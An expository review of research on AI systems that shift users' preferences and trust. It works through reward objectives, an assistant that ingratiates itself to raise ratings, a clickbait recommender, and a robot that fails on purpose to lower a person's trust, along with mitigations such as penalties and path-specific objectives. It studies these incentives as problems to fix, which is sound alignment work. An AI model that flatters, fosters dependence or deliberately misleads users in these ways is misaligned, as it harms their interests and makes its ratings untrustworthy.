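Philosophers and economists dispute whether scores from different versions of a person can be added up as if they were on one scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that one defence of this result depends on doing so, namely that, if the numbers are right, the man gains more as a believer than he loses by becoming one. Saying that a man who truly dreaded conversion would have scored it far below −100 doesn't settle the matter. If he may lower that score to outweigh all the later steps, he may also raise his scores as a believer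 to outweigh it, and so on without end.

Under **final reward**, the person as she is at the end scores every step. This has some appeal because people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. But it gives no weight to what she thought beforehand, so any change is allowed if she ends up approving of it. In the conspiracy example, a single step is enough to make conversion the best policy, because the man scores that step only after it has turned him into a believer.

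A rating given to a whole conversation when it ends resembles final reward. Carroll and colleagues see the same resemblance in the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons, if one treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a step. An annotator reads a whole answer before judging it, so flattery or false confidence early in the answer can change the state in which she judges the rest.

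**Initial reward** judges every outcome by the reward function the person had at the start. The AI gains nothing by making the person easier to please, but it can have an incentive to stop the person from changing. If the man in the example starts out as a believer, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he drifts back to his ordinary self by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him for his preferences again every few months may not help, because a man the system has kept as a believer will say he wants to remain one.

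An AI that acts on a person's initial reward function can also change them into someone who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant acting on his initial reward function encourages him. He becomes a poet, finds he can't stand it and now scores every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his initial reward function.

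A cooking game shows how both real-time and initial reward can fail. A human and a robot make soup together, and the human comes to enjoy whichever job she does. Each onion she delivers moves her preference halfway towards onions, and each plate moves it halfway back towards plates. Every soup needs three onions and one plate. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block a human who prefers plates from reaching them until she carries onions instead, because there are more onions to enjoy delivering. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to stop her from delivering even one onion, since she might come to like it and then prefer to deliver fewer plates.

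**One-step reward**, which Carroll and colleagues call myopic, has the AI maximise only the reward for the present step, as scored by the person in her present state, so any later benefit from changing her doesn't count. But it makes the AI worse at anything that needs planning, and it doesn't protect someone who has already changed. The man who believes in conspiracy theories gets more of them at each step because he wants them now. The usual training of chatbots on human comparisons resembles one-step reward if each complete reply is treated as a step, so the same method can look like final reward or one-step reward depending on what counts as a step.

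These comparisons with real training methods are loose because they assume that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from the data it has, that everyone changes in the same way, and that training covers all the states people will be in. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic. In practice, the learned reward function would mix the preferences of many people in many states of mind, so maximising it would amount to maximising the preferences of an imaginary person.

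**Privileged reward** requires the designer to choose that person deliberately, by picking one cognitive state, θ*, and using its reward function throughout. This works if the designer picks well, but she would have to choose the ordinary man in one story and the energetic woman in the other, and a general-purpose assistant will meet thousands of cases nobody has thought about. Some philosophers would choose an ideal version of the person, who is fully informed and calm, but nobody can collect ratings from that ideal version.

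Carroll and colleagues propose **ParetoUD**, which considers only policies with unambiguous desirability (UD). A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as high as an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing. ParetoUD looks for a Pareto-efficient policy in this group, meaning that no other policy in the group does better by one of the reward functions without doing worse by another. This doesn't require comparing the scales of different reward functions.

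For example, someone is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Whichever career she chose, she would be glad she had chosen it over the other, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But in either career she would regard staying stuck as the worst outcome, so ParetoUD allows the AI to encourage either one. Carroll and colleagues describe the property as a generalisation of a test from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, by which a nudge is acceptable if the person judges it beneficial both before and after. ParetoUD is cautious, though. In the conspiracy example it allows only inaction, and because the personal trainer example has the same numbers, it would never let the trainer nudge the tired woman either.

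Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing influence people wouldn't want or are too risk-averse. They use a few tiny, hand-built examples, which prove that each objective can fail but can't show how often it would. Based on the logic of these examples, I think the case against real-time and final reward is more worrying than the rest, because ordinary ways of collecting feedback resemble those two objectives.

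### How far ahead the AI plans

Whether an AI influenced someone depends on how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing, as this baseline. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have under inaction. This definition is broader than the instrumental control incentive of causal influence diagrams because it includes influence that is only a side effect of pursuing the objective.

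Researchers had disagreed about whether shorter or longer planning horizons make such incentives worse. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by separating three effects of the horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty conversations to make someone dependent on an assistant, a system that learns from episodes of five conversations can't learn to do it.

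A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for the reward lost in exerting it. Their Theorem 1 covers a simple class of DR-MDPs in which the person has two possible reward functions, actions have deterministic results, and one action moves her permanently from the first reward function to the second. Suppose that some policy earns a higher average real-time reward per step after the move than any policy can earn without it. Then, over a long enough horizon, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward makes the move, because the loss from changing her happens once while the gain recurs at every step. For example, if building a permanent bond lowered her ratings by a total of 5 points and the bond then added 0.01 to each later rating, the gain would make up for the loss after 500 further ratings. The theorem does not cover a bond that fades with neglect, because the change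 has to be permanent.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, since a short horizon can leave out later losses caused by influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with clickbait, which gets more engagement than ordinary news at first but leaves users disillusioned and less trusting of the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clickbait earns a reward of 3 and news earns 2, but everything earns 1 once a user is disillusioned. A system that maximises only the next reward shows clickbait. Over five steps, starting with clickbait earns a total of 7, while showing only news earns 10. The best plan earns 11 by showing news four times and then clickbait, when there are no later rewards to lose. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

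Designers therefore can't pick a horizon length that is safe in general. A longer horizon may remove the incentive for clickbait but create one for getting users addicted. Even for a single kind of influence, the incentive can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one DR-MDP that Carroll and colleagues construct, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile with two to five, worthwhile with six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen onward.

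A system can also optimise over a longer horizon than its designers think. Suppose it chooses each video to maximise the predicted length of the whole viewing session, and its designers keep retraining the predictor on the latest data. Retraining updates the predictions to reflect what tends to follow each video under the current policy, and choosing by the new predictions improves that policy. These are the two alternating steps of a standard reinforcement-learning method. With accurate predictions and a stable environment, the system ends up with the policy that a long-term planner would choose, even though each choice looks short-sighted. The same would apply to an assistant that chose each reply by its predicted effect on whether the user renews her subscription.

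### A bond over four turns

This invented example models a user's bond with an assistant in a DR-MDP. The two have a four-turn conversation. The bond, b, starts at 0 and can rise towards 1. At each turn, the assistant gives either a candid reply, which is worth 1 to her as advice and doesn't change b, or an ingratiating one, which is worth 0.7 and moves b halfway from its current value to 1. Her rating of each reply is its worth as advice plus the value of b before the reply.

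Two ingratiating replies followed by two candid ones get ratings of 0.7, 1.2, 1.75 and 1.75, for a total of 5.4. The table compares the plans that put their ingratiating replies first.

| Ingratiating replies | Worth of the advice | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 5.23 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 4.93 | 6.55 |

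Real-time reward is highest with two ingratiating replies. A third would raise b by 0.125 for the one remaining turn, which is less than the 0.3 it loses. A company that watched only the ratings would see an average of 1.35 per reply, compared with 1.0 for constant candour, even though the average worth of the advice has fallen to 0.85.

The final reward is highest with three. The user scores all four replies using the bond she has at the end, so a late increase in b also raises the scores of the earlier replies.

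Under initial reward, b counts as 0 throughout, so the assistant is candid every time. It is also candid under one-step reward, because the current value of b adds the same amount to both replies. The same is true of privileged reward for any fixed b. The assistant is also candid under ParetoUD if inaction means sending no reply, which has a value of 0 and leaves the bond unchanged.

The example is not normatively ambiguous, because constant candour ranks first under every fixed value of b. The user would prefer the same replies as a stranger or as a friend, yet the assistant earns more real-time reward by giving her worse ones. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in a case with two cognitive states. In the first state, inaction scores 5 and influence 0. In the second, inaction scores 25 and influence 20. The person prefers inaction in both, but influence moves them to the second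 state and keeps them there. Over ten steps starting in the first state, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing the person at every step but the last earns 185.

The bonus might still reflect real enjoyment, as in the ten-day example. Carroll and colleagues would give priority to the person's own judgement, on which her reward functions agree. But that judgement is about replies, and she may have a separate view about becoming attached. She might dread depending on a chatbot, or she might be lonely and welcome it. A DR-MDP can express such preferences about her own preferences only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues, who call them meta-preferences, suggest letting reward functions evaluate the move from one reward function to another.

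Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish four kinds of preference that a single θ combines: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. Interaction with AI can change all of them, and the paper's examples include emotional dependence on AI therapists and romantic partners. A user could want the ingratiating reply tonight and still object to being someone who needs it. Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how preferences develop, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. A modeller applying this to the four-turn example would need to know the user's view of the bond as well as her view of each reply.

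How long the assistant should keep ingratiating itself to maximise reward also depends on whether the bond fades. In this example the bond doesn't fade, and each ingratiating reply adds half as much to it as the last, so ingratiation is confined to an opening phase. The plan with the highest real-time reward has one ingratiating reply in two turns, four in ten, and only eight in a hundred. When a bond needs upkeep, ingratiation can become a habit. In the earlier ten-day example, one blunt answer was enough to cool the relationship, and the assistant did best by being agreeable on nine of the ten days.

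One-step reward kept the assistant candid only because the rating used the bond from before the reply. Suppose instead that the user responds to the feeling of growing closer, so her rating is the reply's worth plus the change in b. The first ingratiating reply then gets 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, against 1.0 for a candid one, so even an assistant that considers only the next rating will choose it. A second would get only 0.95, so the assistant stops after one. More generally, it ingratiates itself with anyone whose bond is below 0.4, so new users are the most exposed. The assistant makes the same choices if she rates each reply with the bond she has after reading it. Carroll and colleagues note that feedback on a chatbot's reply can be modelled as coming from the person's state before or after the reply, and for a bond this choice determines whether a one-step horizon offers any protection.

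### When the bond changes which reply she prefers

So far, the user's bond with the AI has inflated all her ratings equally. This inflation cancels out when she compares two replies at the same moment, so a reward model trained on her comparisons would favour candour.

A bond can also change which reply she prefers. Suppose she scores a candid reply 1 whatever the strength of her bond, b, and an ingratiating reply 0.7 + 0.5b. She prefers the candid reply as a stranger, but prefers the ingratiating one once b passes 0.6, which takes two ingratiating replies. Asking her to compare replies no longer solves the problem, because once attached she really does choose the ingratiating one.

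This version is normatively ambiguous, and the objectives differ in new ways over which behaviour they favour. Initial and one-step reward favour candour with a new user, but ingratiation at every turn with a user who arrives already attached, for instance at b = 0.75. Over four turns with a new user, real-time reward is higher for candour (4.0) than for constant ingratiation (3.86), but over five turns it is higher for constant ingratiation (5.03) than for candour (5.0). Final reward is already higher for constant ingratiation over four turns (4.68, against 4.0 for candour).

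Which policies ParetoUD allows depends on what counts as inaction for a chatbot. If inaction means silence, which the user scores at 0 however attached she is, then constant candour and constant ingratiation both qualify. Both are also Pareto-efficient, since she prefers candour as a stranger and ingratiation once attached, so the rule gives no reason to choose between them. If inaction means always answering candidly, only constant candour qualifies, because as a stranger she would score any ingratiating reply below a candid one. Carroll and colleagues faced a similar choice in the clickbait example, where they counted showing ordinary news as inaction and called the decision somewhat arbitrary.

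## Penalties and blocked paths that discourage changing the user

If nobody can say which version of a user should judge an AI, a designer can instead try to discourage the AI from changing her. Researchers have proposed penalizing the AI for the changes it causes, and training it as if some of its effects on her brought no reward. Both methods require specifying how she would have developed otherwise, which is hard when the change is a bond with the AI itself.

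### Penalising predicted changes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops a way to penalize recommenders for shifting users' preferences. It represents a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as a list x of the same length. The value the user gets from an item is x·uₜ, the sum of the products of matching entries. The designer observes only which items the user saw and which she picked, never uₜ itself. The method has four steps.

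1. Learn how users change. A neural network reads a user's history and predicts her next preferences. An assumed rule turns preferences into choices, with higher-valued items more likely, so her actual choices can be used to correct the network.
2. Simulate a new recommender before releasing it. The network predicts the user's preferences, the recommender offers items, and the rule simulates her choice. That choice joins her history and the cycle repeats.
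3. Predict her preferences under a safe baseline. The paper uses two baselines: her preferences at the start, and those she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random.
4. Train the new recommender with a penalty for the gap between her predicted preferences and the baselines.

The gap from a baseline is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe)],

where xₜ is the item she picks under the new recommender. It is large when she has come to enjoy items that her baseline self would not. Subtracting a share of the gap for each baseline amounts, after rescaling, to maximising the expected total of

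xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜ(random).

Three versions of the user therefore score every item: the user as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would have been under random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two versions count.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call the changes in a user's preferences under random recommendations "natural preference shifts". Ideally, they would use the preference changes of someone who could see all the content and fully control how her preferences developed. Random recommendations are a practical substitute that at least removes the system's selection.

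They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle. The users' tastes start near 130°, but users choose more predictably when their tastes lie in two other regions, so a recommender can gain engagement by moving them there. The table shows the total value of the recommendations as scored by each version of the user. The penalised training weighted the three scores equally.

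| Recommender | As she is | As she was at the start | As she would be under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender gets the most engagement from items that users would originally have valued at about zero. The penalty raises that value to 6.21 but reduces engagement by about 30%, which the paper calls a slight loss. The sums are weaker evidence than they seem, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise exactly this sum.

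A real designer would have to train and test on the learned model of users. When Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained long-term recommenders this way, the penalised one still did far better on the users' true preferences, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two correctly, but it more than doubled the score of the unpenalised recommender, the one a designer would most need to detect.

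Equal weights can also leave some of the incentive in place. In the four-turn conversation from the last section, real-time reward was highest with two ingratiating replies. Suppose neither baseline version of the user has a bond with the assistant, so the bond raises only her current score. The average of the three scores is then 4.0 for constant candour, 4.2 for one ingratiating reply and 4.07 for two. The penalty therefore reduces the optimal number of ingratiating replies from two to one. That number would fall to zero only if the two baseline scores together had more than four times the weight of her current score.

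### The natural-shifts and constrained objectives

The natural-shifts objective, one of the eight that Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared for people whose reward functions change, gives the baseline all the weight. The AI maximises the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ).

This method scores each step as the person would have at that point if the AI had done nothing. Unlike initial reward, it allows for changes that would have happened anyway. In the conspiracy example, the man would have remained his ordinary self without the AI's influence, so the AI leaves him alone.

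The objective can still reward harmful influence. Without the AI, the would-be poet would have kept his ambition, so the AI encourages him into a life he hates, just as it does under initial reward. In the clickbait example, a reader who had seen only ordinary news would not be disillusioned and would always score clickbait above news, so the AI keeps showing clickbait to the real reader, who is sick of it.

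Constrained real-time reward uses the person's current scores but allows only policies under which her reward function develops exactly as it would have under inaction:

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | policy) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction).

This avoids both failures, since the AI doesn't encourage the poet and does show the reader news. But in most of the paper's examples, the best policy it allows is to do nothing. Under both objectives, the AI also gives up on helping someone develop better than she would have alone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that such help may be the main reason to build a therapy chatbot or an educational assistant.

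### Blocking the path through trust

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the user's reactions out of the AI's calculation. They divide the state into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z, which is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Trust seems delicate in this sense, because it is hard to say how much a user should trust an assistant, and flattery can raise that trust.

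For each action it considers, the agent predicts how the delicate state would develop if it took a default action instead. It then calculates the reward the considered action would earn if the delicate state developed that way and everything else responded to the action as usual.

In an invented example, a user is doing her taxes over two days. The assistant's reply today, A, affects today's reward, R₁, the state of her records tomorrow, S, and her trust tomorrow, Z. Her records and trust both affect tomorrow's reward, R₂. The graph has three paths from the reply to a reward:

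A → R₁

A → S → R₂

A → Z → R₂

Tomorrow the assistant receives the user's rating if she follows its advice and nothing if she doesn't. She follows it 50% of the time if her trust is low and 90% of the time if it is high. By default, the assistant gives a plain answer, which leaves her trust low.

| Reply today | Points today | Rating tomorrow if she follows the advice | Chance she follows it | Ordinary total | Total with trust held low |
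|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 3.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Asking her to sort her receipts | 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Flattery | 2.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

An ordinary assistant flatters her because flattery has the highest total, 2.9 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.7. With trust held low, flattery earns only 2.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.9, so the assistant asks her to sort her receipts instead. An assistant that maximised only today's points would give the plain answer. Blocking the path through trust therefore still lets the assistant plan ahead through its effect on her records.

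Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective allows no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state, because the graph the agent optimises for contains no path from its action to that state. When the agent acts over several steps, they also cut the arrows from the robust state to the delicate one. If the sorted receipts saved the user money and this made her trust the assistant more, the gain in trust would not count either.

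The agent can still respond to the delicate state it finds. In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and gets 10 points, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way and gets 1 point. If the person has already fallen in, the path-specific agent takes the short path. An assistant trained this way would likewise use trust that a user already had.

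The designer can estimate the default course of the delicate state by simulating a trustworthy policy, using a rule for how the state usually changes, or holding it at its current value. Two remedies for reward tampering discussed earlier are special cases of this. The first rewards the agent through a frozen model of the user's preferences, which holds the delicate state fixed. The second uses the reward function the user would have given after the agent followed a harmless policy, which simulates a default.

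Farquhar and colleagues tried all three estimates on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Each estimate slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that the ordinary behaviour of an agent with no motive to change that state seldom does harm. The simulation did not meet this condition.

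The calculation also needs a causal model that experiments alone usually can't supply. In the tax example, an experimenter would need to observe a user who had received flattery but whose trust was at the level a plain answer would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, researchers can calculate such effects in a simulation but can't identify them from experiments without further assumptions.

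*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that blocks more paths by having the agent optimise only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of its action. The approval is meant to account for long-term consequences. The paper proves, by the same graphical test, that the agent has a control incentive on the state immediately after its action and on that step's reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards. If the user gives the approval after the reply has affected her, the agent may still have an incentive to flatter her, so a designer worried about flattery would want someone else to give it.

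### Removing an incentive or hiding it

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish between removing an incentive and hiding it. A designer can remove an incentive by restricting what the system can affect or by heavily penalising influence. To hide an incentive, the designer has the system optimise with an inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs do not affect some part of the user. Path-specific objectives hide incentives by this definition, although Farquhar and colleagues say these objectives remove them. The two papers differ because they describe different graphs. The path through trust is absent from the graph used for training but still exists in the world.

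The difference matters most for side effects. Suppose the most useful answers also make users dependent on an assistant. A penalty on dependence gives the assistant a reason to hold back, even if it gains nothing from the dependence. An assistant that ignores dependence will give the answers anyway. Carroll, Foote and colleagues count such side effects as influence, partly because Farquhar and colleagues showed with a simulated recommender how much an agent can change people without an incentive to.

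However, a penalty for changing the user can give the assistant an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause. Suppose a user is wary of an assistant, but a friend's praise is about to make her trust it. If the penalty is measured from her initial trust and outweighs the reward the assistant would get from her trusting it, the assistant has an incentive to keep her wary. Blocking the path through trust doesn't create this incentive. A penalised assistant may also gain reward by changing the user in ways that the learned model of users fails to detect.

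### Measuring a bond against the AI's absence

An inaction baseline counts all of a user's trust in an assistant as influence, whether the assistant earned that trust or manipulated her into it, because she would have no bond with the assistant if it didn't exist. A recommender's users, by contrast, would have had political opinions without it, so a designer can at least try to estimate what those opinions would have been.

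If trust affects how a student scores her lessons, constrained real-time reward rules out any tutor she would come to trust, even one she trusts because its explanations work. Under the natural-shifts objective, each lesson gets the score a stranger would give it. This does no harm in the four-turn conversation, where it favours candour, but a stranger might give a low score to a hard exercise that a trusting student would attempt and learn from. Under a path-specific objective with silence as the default, the tutor plans as if the student had no trust in it. If a student with no trust ignores all advice, every lesson looks equally useless, so the tutor has no reason to prefer a good one.

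The best defence of the inaction baseline is that it identifies changes to examine without classing them as harmful. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say that no list of safe changes is likely to be complete, so a large gap from the baseline is only a reason to investigate further. Carroll, Foote and colleagues add that inaction is useful for theoretical analysis even when it is hard to define in practice, and that this difficulty is a reason for caution. This defence seems adequate for opinions, since some recommenders will produce much larger gaps than others. It is weaker for bonds, because every assistant that anyone comes to trust will produce a gap, and the size of the gap shows how much trust the assistant gained but not how it gained that trust.

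### Three other baselines for a tutor

The measured change in a user's trust depends on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Two AI tutors each teach a student maths for ten lessons, and each student's trust rises from 0.3 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The accurate tutor is usually right and mildly friendly, while the flattering tutor is often wrong but full of praise. Without the praise and friendliness in their replies, trust would have risen to 0.7 for the accurate tutor and fallen to 0.2 for the flattering one. With a rival company's tutor, either student's trust would have reached 0.6.

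| Baseline | Influence counted for the accurate tutor | Influence counted for the flattering tutor |
|---|---|---|
| No tutor (trust of 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trust at the start (0.3) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same tutor in a plain style (0.7 or 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Rival tutor (0.6) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

**The bond at the start.** A penalty measured from this baseline treats trust that a tutor earned by being right the same as trust it won by flattery. If the penalty were strong enough, even an accurate tutor would have a reason to keep its student as wary in the tenth lesson as in the first. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object more generally that people change without being manipulated, and that many of these changes are good for them. The best reply is to use the baseline in a path-specific objective instead of a penalty. The tutor can then plan each lesson as if trust will stay at its current level, and update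 that level before the next lesson. It gains nothing by keeping the student wary, and it can take account of trust she has already formed.

**A plainly styled assistant.** Using a plainly restyled version of each tutor's own replies as the baseline distinguishes the tutors, because it keeps each one's mistakes and removes only its manner. Comparing both with a single plain and accurate assistant that reached 0.7 would instead give an influence of 0.1 for each. But the restyled version changes whenever the tutor does. Farquhar and colleagues require a baseline that does not depend on the current policy, because the standard proofs that training converges would not otherwise apply. The restyled version is therefore better suited to auditing a finished tutor than to training one.

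Another objection is that no style is neutral. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that framing changes what people prefer, and argue that systems that structure interaction are never neutral. Students may disagree, for example, about whether a terse tutor is honest or cold. A designer can reply that the baseline doesn't have to be neutral as long as it is public and the same for everyone, so that others can challenge it.

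An AI can flatter through content as well as style, for instance when a tutor tells a student that her faulty proof is correct. Removing the friendly tone would leave that false praise in the baseline. An independent checker can catch it in maths, but helps much less with advice about whether to take a job in another city, where there may be no correct answer to check against.

**A rival assistant.** Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender means random items, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. A competitor is a realistic baseline for a student who would use another tutor if this one did not exist. But if the competitor also flatters its students, this tutor could flatter as much as is common in the market without penalty. A designer could instead choose a rival that independent auditors had found accurate and restrained.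 The comparison would then show the effect of using this tutor instead of a good alternative, but, as the table shows, it would not reveal how either tutor gained the student's trust.

A rival app is also a poor baseline for attachment, because people become attached to a particular figure. Someone who would have become equally attached to another companion app could still suffer if she lost the one she has.

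Kanwal and Tran propose limiting an AI's influence on a person, measured against a reference policy, with a cap on each step and a cumulative budget. They say the right reference depends on the person's culture and stage of development. With an AI tutor, the budget would limit a student's bond that grew too slowly to exceed the cap in any one lesson. The reference would still have to be chosen so that trust the tutor earned by being right did not count against the budget.

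For path-specific objectives, a designer could split the student's attitude into two variables, her belief that the tutor is accurate and her fondness for it, and treat only fondness as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues do something similar in their recommender test, treating users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, on the assumption that building loyalty through good service is acceptable. With this split, the tutor could gain from being right, but any gain that depended on making the student fonder of it would not count. The tutor would still gain from flattery that directly made her overestimate its accuracy. Fondness may also make her think the tutor is more accurate, so the designer would need to know how much of her belief came from fondness.

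## Robots that plan around a person's trust

A tutor may gain from a student's belief that it is accurate, even if it gains nothing from her fondness. Roboticists have long studied this kind of trust because it affects what people do. People take work away from a capable robot if they distrust it, and let a poor one make serious mistakes if they trust it. Some roboticists' models treat trust as a state variable and let the robot plan how to change it.

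### Clearing a table

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues present a model called the trust-POMDP in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* and its longer journal version, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018). A robot arm clears three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person working with it can let it continue or step in and move the object herself. The team scores points for each object.

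| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The state consists of which objects are still on the table and how much the person trusts the robot, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot can see the objects but not the trust, so it keeps a probability for each trust level. The model uses trust as a summary of the whole interaction history, so it assumes that two people with the same trust will respond to the robot in the same way, however they came to trust it.

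Chen and colleagues learned how trust changes by having 222 people watch videos of the robot online and report their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and the fall was larger when trust had been higher. When the person stepped in, trust stayed level or dropped slightly.

A second rule links trust to intervention. A person's trust determines b, her estimate of the robot's chance of succeeding with the object it is reaching for. The probability that she lets it continue is

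P(continue) = σ(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. For the glass, the sum in brackets is 12b − 9. If she gives the robot a 50% chance of success, she lets it try the glass about 5% of the time, and if she gives it 90%, she lets it try 86% of the time. With a bottle, she lets it continue 62% of the time even at b = 0.5, because dropping a bottle costs nothing.

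The best plan for a reliable robot is therefore to move the bottles first, when the person has little reason to interfere, and leave the glass until she trusts the robot more. Chen and colleagues compared this plan with a robot that ignored trust and went for the glass first, then the can. Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention wasted points. In an online experiment with 201 people, the trust-aware robot led to 31% fewer interventions on the glass and 54% fewer on the can. In an experiment with a real arm and 20 people, it led to 71% fewer on the glass and none on the can. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more in both experiments.

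However, average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones, so the robot that began with the glass gained a lot of trust whenever someone let it try. The trust-aware robot did better because it attempted the risky objects after it had earned some trust.

The experiments are better evidence for this ordering than for the exact rule linking trust to behaviour. A rule in which people's estimates of the robot never changed fitted the online data almost as well, with a log-likelihood of −156.4 against −153.4. Both rules fitted poorly, which Chen and colleagues attribute to large differences between people.

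### When losing trust helps the team

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. The team loses 7.8 points on average when the robot tries to move the glass, so the person should step in. They also let the robot fail on purpose with any object and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3, so the team lost little when the robot deliberately failed with a bottle.

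The best plan now starts with the can, to test the person's trust. If she stops the robot, her trust is already low, and the robot has no need to reduce it. If she lets it continue, the robot infers that she trusts it and deliberately fails with the bottles, so that she is likely to stop it when it reaches for the glass.

This plan scored −1.36 on average over 10,000 simulated runs, while a plan that maximised trust scored −1.65. The trust-maximising robot went for the glass first, partly because a failure does less damage when trust is still low. More trust doesn't always improve the team's performance, at least when the robot is less capable than the person thinks.

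The difference is small, though, and no people took part in this comparison. The robot fails on purpose only because the arm can't speak. If it could warn people that it often drops glasses, it would not need to mislead them about bottles, which it can lift reliably. The strategy also relies on trust being a single number, so that failures with bottles make the person doubt the robot with glass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trust may have several dimensions. They also assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, which might not stay true for long if it fails on purpose.

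In terms of causal influence diagrams, the robot has an instrumental control incentive on trust, which can lead it to raise or lower trust. A path-specific objective that held trust at its current level would remove the robot's reason to drop the bottles, and also its reason to build trust with the bottles before trying the glass.

### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simpler account of how trust changes. They describe a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1. It has two parameters: α counts good experience with the robot and β counts bad experience. The predicted level of trust is the mean,

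α / (α + β).

Each success adds wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. Suppose wˢ = 1 and wᶠ = 2, and a person starts at α = 2 and β = 2, so her mean trust is 0.50. Three successes bring her to (5, 2) and raise her mean trust to 0.71. One failure then brings her to (5, 4) and lowers it to 0.56. After twenty successes instead of three, she would be at (22, 2), and one failure would lower her mean trust only from 0.92 to 0.85.

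Guo and Yang chose this form to match three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually affect it more than successes, and it settles down over repeated interactions. If the robot succeeds with probability r, trust settles at

r wˢ / (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ).

With the gains above, a robot that is right 90% of the time ends up with a trust of 0.82.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials, reporting their trust after each one. Its predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, lower than those of two earlier models. They also sorted the participants by how their trust changed into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers".

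In this model, the order of successes and failures affects trust along the way but not its final level. A person who sees one failure and then three successes ends with a trust level of 0.56, the same as if the failure had come last. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which early robot failures damaged trust much more than late ones, so a bad start may be harder to overcome than the model predicts.

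### Distrust in a search mission

Guo and colleagues used the Beta model in the search mission introduced earlier, in which a robot advises its partner whether to wear heavy protective gear. (The update equation in their paper attaches the gains for success and failure to the wrong cases. Here α always counts good experience, as it does in Guo and Yang's original.)

The team searches 15 sites, and each site's chance of containing a threat is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The person has an advance report of the danger, and the robot gets a more accurate estimate by scanning the site. Gear protects her but takes time. With the paper's weights for health and time, the penalties are as follows.

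| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
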